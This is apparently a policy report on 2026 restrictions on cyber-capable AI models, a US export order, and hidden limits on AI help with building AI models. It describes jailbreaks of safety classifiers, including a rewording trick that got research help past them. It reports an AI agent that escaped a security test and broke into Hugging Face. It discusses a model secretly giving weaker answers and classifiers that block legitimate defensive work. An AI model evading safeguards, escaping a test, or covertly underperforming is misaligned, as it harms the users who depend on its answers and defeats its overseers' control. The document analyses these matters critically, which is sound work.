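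Small testing firms can qualify for the middle tier, but they need more paperwork if they lack a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. They must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and show evidence of recent client work, which excludes new firms and consultants who work alone. Testing a client's systems requires separate approval.

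Some defenders may be unwilling or unable to meet the conditions. Individuals have to show a government identity document and may have to take a live photo of themselves, which would discourage researchers who use pseudonyms. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to check for misuse. A researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement, as Bratus was, may not be free to agree to this. OpenAI warned of limits for customers who do not let it keep data and for those who reach its models through another company's platform.

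Foreign defenders had less access at the start. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the companies set their tiers ad hoc, without shared standards for who qualifies or how to appeal. It exaggerates when it argues that gatekeeping leaves out every country except the United States. In June Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing members in more than 15 countries, and its verification programme accepts national identity cards, which the United States does not issue. By October it had published detailed criteria, and it lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days. But it reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government, so a foreign electricity company's testers depend partly on American officials for that access.

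Even after expanding, Glasswing had only about 200 members, while Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In August, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, available in its code-scanning product and started a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A scanning product helps companies check their own code without giving every employee a model that will write exploits on request.

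### What defenders gained from Mythos Preview

Glasswing members quickly found many flaws. In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

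Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were serious. The remaining reports still took up people's time, but far less than a tool that raises mostly false alarms would.

Repairs came much more slowly. By the time of the update, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced repairs. But several maintainers said they lacked capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Keeping the model from attackers gives defenders time, but how much they benefit depends on how quickly they can repair their software.

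Independent evidence supports part of Anthropic's case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had done so. The network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

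Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws reported across 21 large organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but those organisations were also spending much more to find them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, confirmed only one minor flaw among the model's findings.

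### Whether weaker models could do the same work

Restricting Mythos Preview would mainly hold back defenders if attackers could do the same work with a model that anyone can download. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this with small, cheap models, most of them downloadable. He gave eight of them the part of the FreeBSD operating system containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight noticed it. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

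Fort's company, AISLE, sells a rival security system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he told the models where to look and gave them hints. Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether they could find and exploit a flaw without help. He later gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognised every time that the code was safe, and three reported a flaw every time. In a large program, such false alarms would make the real flaws hard to pick out.

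*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), an August post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, provides stronger evidence. It describes a system that directs a model through the search for flaws. The system reproduced Anthropic's findings and discovered new flaws. It worked with Claude models already on sale and with GLM 5.1, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The new flaws matter more because nobody could have told the system where to look.

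Restricting Mythos Preview therefore probably denied attackers more help with writing exploits than with finding flaws. Downloadable models were also catching up. In June the security company Graphistry said that GLM-5.2 was the first downloadable model it would recommend for near-frontier security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). People on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards.

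A commentary from the think tank CEPA argues that restrictions at best delay determined hackers. Delay can be useful, as intelligence officials said of encryption controls in the 1990s. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, so defenders had at least some time to fix their software first.

Restrictions on the public models more clearly hindered defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. CEPA's commentary identifies the intruder as an OpenAI model that had escaped from a security test. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, Hugging Face's staff sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their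 own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that the company did not name the American model whose safeguards had blocked it.

Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards. It saw another benefit in using its own machines, because the stolen credentials in the records never left them. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack. Trusted access also has to be arranged in advance. Anthropic's lowest tier covers incident response, but the company aims to decide on applications within two days, which is too slow for a defender who applies after the intruder is inside.

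## The US export order on two Claude models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later.

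### From a voluntary framework to a worldwide shutdown

Ten days before the export order, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing the most capable models. AI companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models were good enough at hacking to qualify. Under a further clause, nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models, but the clause did not change Commerce's existing powers under export law.

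Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, while officials were still designing the framework. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that had given vetted organisations access to Mythos Preview. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

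Amazon researchers then got around those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic now needed a licence for any export of either model, including deemed exports, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply, News Times (2026) reported, based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

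Under the rule on deemed exports, the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including foreign engineers at Anthropic. A company can often tell from an internet connection which country a user is in, but not the user's citizenship. Requests also reach a model indirectly, through other companies' products and automated agents. Anthropic therefore blocked Americans from using the two models too, although the order did not restrict them. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

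On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the order by exempting a list of "trusted partners", along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. So for a few days Mythos was back in use while Fable, which had more safeguards, was not. Commerce could name the organisations that would use Mythos, but it could not do the same for Fable, which was meant for the general public.

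On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and to work with the government on future releases. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes a passage of Lutnick's letter in which Commerce keeps the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

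### An export rule for something that stays at home

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

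Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is § 744.22(b) of the export rules, which covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries including China and Russia.

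The second ground fits badly, because it made a programmer in Toronto need a licence under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared. The first ground has no such list of countries, but it raises a procedural question. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He was describing "is informed" letters in general, so the House members' question about the 2018 statute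 remains largely open.

Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a model as an export. Someone abroad who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which Mayer Brown notes were still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have it.

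Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds a weakness in that argument, because the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled object code even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

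Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favourable to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. Model weights are clearly technology, so Commerce could at least restrict which Anthropic employees handle them. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. That would support a ban on such answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which is a question of fact.

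No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The Karn and Bernstein encryption cases ended similarly, with the government relaxing its rules before a final ruling.

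Bloomberg published the order on 16 June. The Commerce Department did not publish it, the technical evaluation behind it, or any standard for deciding when another company's model would need a licence. Amazon's report also stayed private. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, and that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacement and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic, but if its account is correct, it is hard to see which evaluation led to the order.

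### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could make a "cyber weapon" work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The concern was reasonable in principle. Anthropic itself had decided that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people can easily get past those safeguards, Fable could pose the kind of risk that leads governments to intervene with other technologies. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that a control on such a model "could be justifiable", because the model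 might give a hostile group an advantage against banks and infrastructure. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing two days before the order.

Anthropic objected that this bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic also argued that every company's safeguards have such narrow gaps, so a government that withdrew a model for each one would halt almost all new releases.

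These results are good evidence that Fable's output in Amazon's tests was ordinary, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced. A harder test would check whether someone using the bypass could get Fable to find flaws that Mythos 5 can find and older models cannot. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither it nor the government described such a test.

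Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, read the report at Anthropic's request. She argued on the blog of her company, Luta Security, that the behaviour it described could not be removed without making the model worse at defence. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and to check the fix it has to write a test that triggers the flaw. Such a test is close to the proof of concept that researchers attach to their bug reports. Anyone who can see the fix can also work out what the flaw was.

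Moussouris's argument explains why no classifier could cleanly separate the two activities, but it doesn't follow that a company shouldn't try. Turning a flaw into a working attack often takes much more work. An attacker may have to combine several flaws, get past a system's protections and make the result reliable, and a classifier can block help with those later stages while still allowing repairs. Moussouris accepts a version of this, since she later wrote that only the safeguards most likely to catch defenders needed to be removed.

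More than 100 security experts and executives, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. They sent it on 14 June, two days after the order (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the effort. The signatories also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks in future.

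The letter shows what many practitioners thought of the order, but it adds little evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The letter's two main claims are also in tension. According to SC Media, the signatories described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also as essential tools for defenders. If other models are nearly as good, attackers gain little from a bypass, but defenders also lose little when the models are unavailable. In the British test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had completed, which suggests that the first claim understated the models' ability, at least at exploitation.

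Nearly everybody in the argument had something at stake:

- Anthropic was losing sales of its best model and had every reason to call the bypass minor.
- Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and also supplies its computing power. Some people suspected a commercial motive for its warning, but Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, thinks those theories make little sense, since Amazon was putting its own investment at risk.
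- The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The NSA was also using Mythos for its own cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times report that the Center for AI Safety cites, which would give part of the government a reason to keep the model from foreigners.
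- Moussouris sells help with handling vulnerabilities, and many of the letter's signatories work for companies that use these models. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she was criticising a department she advises.

Foreign competitors benefited immediately. The day after the order, Z.ai released its downloadable model GLM-5.2 and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Training a model takes longer than a day, so only the advertising could have been a response to the order, although Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as one too. GLM-5.2 would have been available to attackers with or without the controls on Fable.

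On the public evidence, Amazon's report did not justify withdrawing both models worldwide. That judgement could change if the government had evidence of a more serious bypass, but it could have described that danger in general terms without revealing the method.

### The safety margin

Much of the disagreement came from how Anthropic had set Fable's safety classifiers. In a simplified account, Anthropic divides security requests into three groups: benign, ambiguous (such as searching for vulnerabilities), and plainly harmful (such as building a chain of exploits). The classifiers block the ambiguous and harmful requests. They also block some requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

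The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes, and one that started blocking exactly where harm begins would let some harmful requests through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and some security professionals were complaining about blocked defensive work before the government acted.

A wide margin also means that getting past a safeguard doesn't always unlock dangerous behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak, or technique for bypassing safeguards. A minor jailbreak only reaches requests inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole range of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor, meaning that the model had done something the company blocked only as a precaution. But an official who knew that Fable was supposed to refuse the request, and saw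 it comply, could naturally conclude that the safeguards had failed.

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends those requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often. The 99 per cent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not measure how well the classifier would stop a different technique or how many ordinary programmers it interrupts.

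Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Those organisations depend on Fable, so the stricter classifier affects them most. They did get back a model they had lost completely for more than two weeks, and the fallback still answers many requests that Fable will not. But if Anthropic's tests are right, defenders lost some of Fable's help so that the company could block something eight other models would do.

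### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass must be before a company, or a government, should act. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The version it published on 30 June scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do as much | Even experts work significantly faster |
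| Breadth | Helps with a narrow target | Works for many targets or attack techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skill and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known online |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real damage. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also opened a program for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

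Amazon's finding would apparently have scored low on capability gain, given Anthropic's tests. It would apparently also have scored low on ease of weaponization, because the process Moussouris described had several manual steps. Its breadth is hard to judge because the report is unpublished. Its discoverability was probably low until the order made the technique famous.

A scale like this would have let both sides argue about something more specific than whether a jailbreak existed. But the companies scoring the jailbreaks also sell the models, so they have a reason to give low scores. The four criteria also leave out the harm a repair can do to defenders. A jailbreak could score low on all four and still lead to a classifier that does more harm than the jailbreak would have.

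### What was different from 2015

The June order repeated several features of the intrusion-software rule that BIS proposed in 2015. It restricted attackers and defenders alike, and it applied to foreign colleagues in the same office. It also left out an exemption for a company's own staff, which Commerce had to add two weeks later. If the aim was to have Anthropic repair its safeguards quickly, the order worked against that aim by barring some of the engineers who could do it.

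| | 2015 proposal | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Tools and knowledge connected with intrusion software | All use of two named models by foreign nationals |
| Public comment | Two months | None |
| When it took effect | Never | Immediately |
| First relief for defenders | Exemptions for activities, such as vulnerability disclosure | Exemptions for listed organisations |
| Whose agreement a change needed | Commerce's, and 41 governments' for the Wassenaar text | Commerce's |
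| Outcome | A narrower public rule in 2022 | No licence requirement, but a stricter safety classifier |

Undoing the 2026 order took 18 days instead of years partly because Commerce could act without asking any other government. But urgency mattered more. Washington itself caused most of the earlier delay, and no American rule was in force during that time. The 2026 order took effect the evening it arrived, cutting off a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government also had to worry that a long ban would weaken confidence in American AI companies generally.

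Anthropic could also train a new classifier in two weeks and give Commerce a specific repair to approve. Nobody could have offered a similar repair in 2015, because a security company could not change the meaning of "intrusion software" by altering its products. The talks were private, so it is unclear whether the repair persuaded officials or gave them a respectable way out of a decision they already regretted.

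The slower process produced a better rule in 2022, because a researcher can read its definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response and work out whether a message needs a licence. The June 2026 settlement left no public standard for the next model. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls in the George W. Bush administration, welcomed the lifting of the restrictions but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

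Other companies had already adjusted. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step taken at the government's request. The framework was still formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it could expect a letter. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

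### The safeguards in December 2026

By December Anthropic had released two more versions, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and all three still ran classifiers on every request. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, explains that requests for offensive techniques, such as building exploits or malware, fall back to Opus 4.8. Fable can help with routine security tasks, but Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates".

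The user sees a notice when the conversation switches to the weaker model, and in Claude's apps it stays on that model until the user switches back. Customers who build on the API have to set up this fallback themselves, or a blocked request stops. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a defender who gives Fable a log full of an intruder's commands may trigger them without asking for help with an attack.

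Anthropic has not published how often it blocks requests by mistake. However, its billing policy is to charge for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, and it says these are in the categories with the fewest false alarms: biology, distillation and frontier AI development. Cybersecurity is not on that list, so as of September the cybersecurity classifiers were apparently still making more mistakes than the classifiers for those three categories.

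Vetting does not solve the problem for Fable users. On the same page, Anthropic directs people with legitimate defensive work to its Cyber Verification Program, but for its Opus models rather than Fable. It is considering a separate allocation of Fable for cyberdefence but has not yet announced who could apply.

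## Limits on AI help with building AI models, June to December 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited how much the model would help people build large language models (LLMs) such as Fable itself. This is the most direct test so far of restricting AI help with AI research. At first, Anthropic weakened Fable's answers to such requests without telling users. AI researchers protested, and within about two days the company agreed to make the limit visible. The US export order then took the model offline three days after its release (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*).

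### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic described the limit on page 13 of the system card, the 319-page safety report that came with the model. It replaced that passage two days later, but several writers had already copied it. In the text that Willison (2026) quoted, the limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic gave three examples:

- building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares huge amounts of text and feeds it to a new model in the first stage of training
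- building distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the training over many chips and keeps them in step
- designing machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic

"Frontier" usually means the most capable models, but the passage set no threshold of size or computing power. A student training a small model on eight chips may need some of the same code as a company with thousands, so a classifier has to infer the likely purpose from the rest of the conversation.

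Fable's safeguards for hacking and biology sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. For AI development, Fable still answered, but less effectively. Anthropic named three methods it might use to do this. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction the user cannot see. A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. The model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the system replaces a list *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength of the change. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the system can switch on for certain requests while the main model stays the same.

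It is unclear what a weakened answer looked like. Anthropic promised that Fable would still respond helpfully, but also disclosed, in the card's discussion of model welfare, that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures (Anthropic, 2026). An engineer can usually work around an incomplete answer, but a subtle mistake in training code can waste days of expensive computing.

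Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If "traffic" means requests, that is about 300 in a million. The estimate doesn't show how many of those affected were building frontier models. All 300 requests could have come from Anthropic's rivals, or 100 could have come from rivals and 200 from other people. In the second case, the safeguard would have been wrong about only 0.02 per cent of legitimate requests. The share of organisations is also inconclusive. If 100,000 organisations used Fable, 0.1 per cent of them would be 100, which is far more than the number of companies that train frontier models.

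### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up AI development overall, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. It was particularly concerned, as it had written in a February 2026 risk report, that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers most willing to break the terms would ignore the ban, so Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi's review of the system card, reports that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as the main target, because closing their accounts does little to stop them.

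Anthropic gave a further reason for the safeguard in its assessment of the risks if Fable itself misbehaved. A model that secretly undermined research at another leading AI company could do great damage. Anthropic counted the safeguard as partial protection because it gave such companies less reason to use Fable in their research.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model was not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers. The limit is compatible with that judgment, because a model can save a rival months of work without being able to do a researcher's whole job, but Zvi saw a tension between them. The two positions do mean that Anthropic set a much lower bar for restricting other developers than for declaring that its own use of the model had become dangerous.

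### The reversal

The protests began within hours of the release. Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that requests for help with frontier development would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June and listed the change among the corrections at the front. The new passage repeats the concern about less careful developers but leaves out the estimates of traffic and organisations.

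In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because doing so let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). It said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing by users, whereas a hidden one can be narrower.

If an engineer at a rival company asks Fable for help and sees a notice that Opus has taken over, the engineer can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. Each attempt reveals a little more about what the classifier misses. To resist this, Anthropic needs a wide safety margin, as it does for hacking, which means the classifier also flags some innocent requests. One user quoted by Zvi said that Fable helped with research on the inner workings of models as long as the user kept adding "for safety reasons" and never wrote "improve". Zvi suspected that people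 making such claims were mostly joking, but pointed out that someone with bad intentions could use the same trick.

The explanation is sound, but hiding the safeguard would have protected it less than Anthropic implied, because the company had announced the safeguard in a public document. A rich developer could have detected it by giving Fable and Opus the same measurable task, such as making a training program run faster, and checking whether Fable's usual advantage had disappeared. This test takes longer than reading a notice, but the developers Anthropic most wanted to stop could have paid for it more easily than a university group could.

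Zvi also argued that hiding the safeguard harmed people whose requests it never affected, because a user who gets a poor answer about machine learning cannot tell an ordinary mistake from a deliberate one. Using illustrative numbers, he reasoned that if the safeguard affects 0.03 per cent of requests but users start to distrust the answers to 3 per cent, an open fallback on 0.3 per cent would do less harm. Even if a visible safeguard affects ten times as many people, each of them at least knows what happened and gets an answer from Opus.

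### The objection that Anthropic deceived its users

Nathan Lambert builds open models, which anyone can download, and had recently led work at the research institute AI2. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". He feared that a later system might secretly manipulate a workplace whose use of AI it classified as unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had not done this. He wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

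Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly filter requests about hacking and biology, and asked why it had not built a similar classifier for AI research. The reversal introduced roughly that kind of classifier, so it addressed this objection more fully than the other two.

Zvi replied to the angriest critics that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways users cannot see. For example, training makes models avoid sexual or violent material, and developers do not always know what else it inhibits. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought hidden limits were new, but such training affects all users alike, whereas the Fable safeguard picked out certain requests and returned a worse answer that looked like the model's best effort. Export-grade encryption was also deliberately weakened, but buyers could look up the key length. Zvi still thought Anthropic should have known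 the secrecy was unacceptable.

### The objection that safety was a cover for monopoly

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". According to Goldman, he wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball was warning about how the measure would look and did not necessarily share the suspicion. Zvi reports that after the reversal, Ball praised the company for correcting itself quickly and considered its remaining safeguards crude but basically necessary.

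Some evidence suggests a commercial motive. Anthropic's terms ban using Claude to develop competing models, however safe those models are. The system card describes the measure as "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release, and investors value a lead over competitors.

Zvi answers that Anthropic probably had both motives, and that a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals use its best product to build their own. That is a reason to think the company has a right to impose the limit, but it isn't evidence that the limit makes anyone safer.

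A better test is whether the rule fits the reason Anthropic gave for it. The company was worried about developers with weak safeguards, but the rule depends on the topic of a request, not on the safeguards of whoever sends it. A developer with excellent safeguards would apparently get the same fallback as a reckless one. Anthropic could reply that it can't reliably check another company's safeguards, and that faster progress is risky whoever makes it. The second reply would also apply to Anthropic's own research.

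### The objection that the leading company exempted itself

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, made this argument in a thread that Willison quotes. He proposed that if the company with the best model wants to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", and power would be spread more evenly. Anthropic had done the reverse, keeping Fable's full abilities for its own research and limiting them for other developers. Howard added that he did not want to slow AI down himself.

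His proposal would still allow the best models to improve. Several companies with access to the best model could each use it to build a better one. Whoever succeeded would then have to stop using the new model for research, but would already have built it.

The charge that Anthropic exempts itself does not depend on the proposal. If help from a very capable model makes AI research dangerously fast, Anthropic is one of the places where that is most likely to happen. The company's implicit answer is that it has safeguards other developers may lack, but it is judging its own case. Anthropic could also argue that it would lose its lead by stopping alone, because competitors use their models in the same way. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. This competition is a reason for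 companies to limit themselves together, but it does little to justify a rule that one company writes for everybody else.

Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the limit concentrated research ability in one company. He imagined Fable turning away people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. His examples were somewhat exaggerated, because most medical researchers don't train frontier language models. Many would be more likely to trigger Fable's biology safeguards, which are much broader.

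### Researchers with legitimate reasons to ask

In computer security, defenders are fairly easy to describe, even if a classifier cannot always recognise them. In AI research, at least four groups have a good claim to Fable's help, and the limit affects them differently.

Anthropic tested whether its models refuse to help safety researchers, who study how models go wrong and how to control them. The test used single coding requests with a clear safety purpose. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, refused least often of any model tested. Fable refused slightly more often, but less than all older models. These results are encouraging, but counting refusals would not have shown the effect of the first version of the limit, under which Fable would have given worse answers instead of refusing. The requests were also much easier cases than helping safety researchers train their own models, which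 they sometimes give deliberate flaws.

Academics rarely have the computing power to train a frontier model, but some design chips or look for better ways to divide training among machines, and Anthropic had named both subjects. The limit could therefore affect a professor of computer architecture more than a biologist who trains a medium-sized model.

Understanding AI reports a worry that the hidden limit would prevent academics from benchmarking Fable. If an outside group had tested how well Fable could build AI systems, a low score could have been due to either the model's limited ability or the safeguard. A government that relied on the test might then have underestimated the unrestricted model that Anthropic itself was using.

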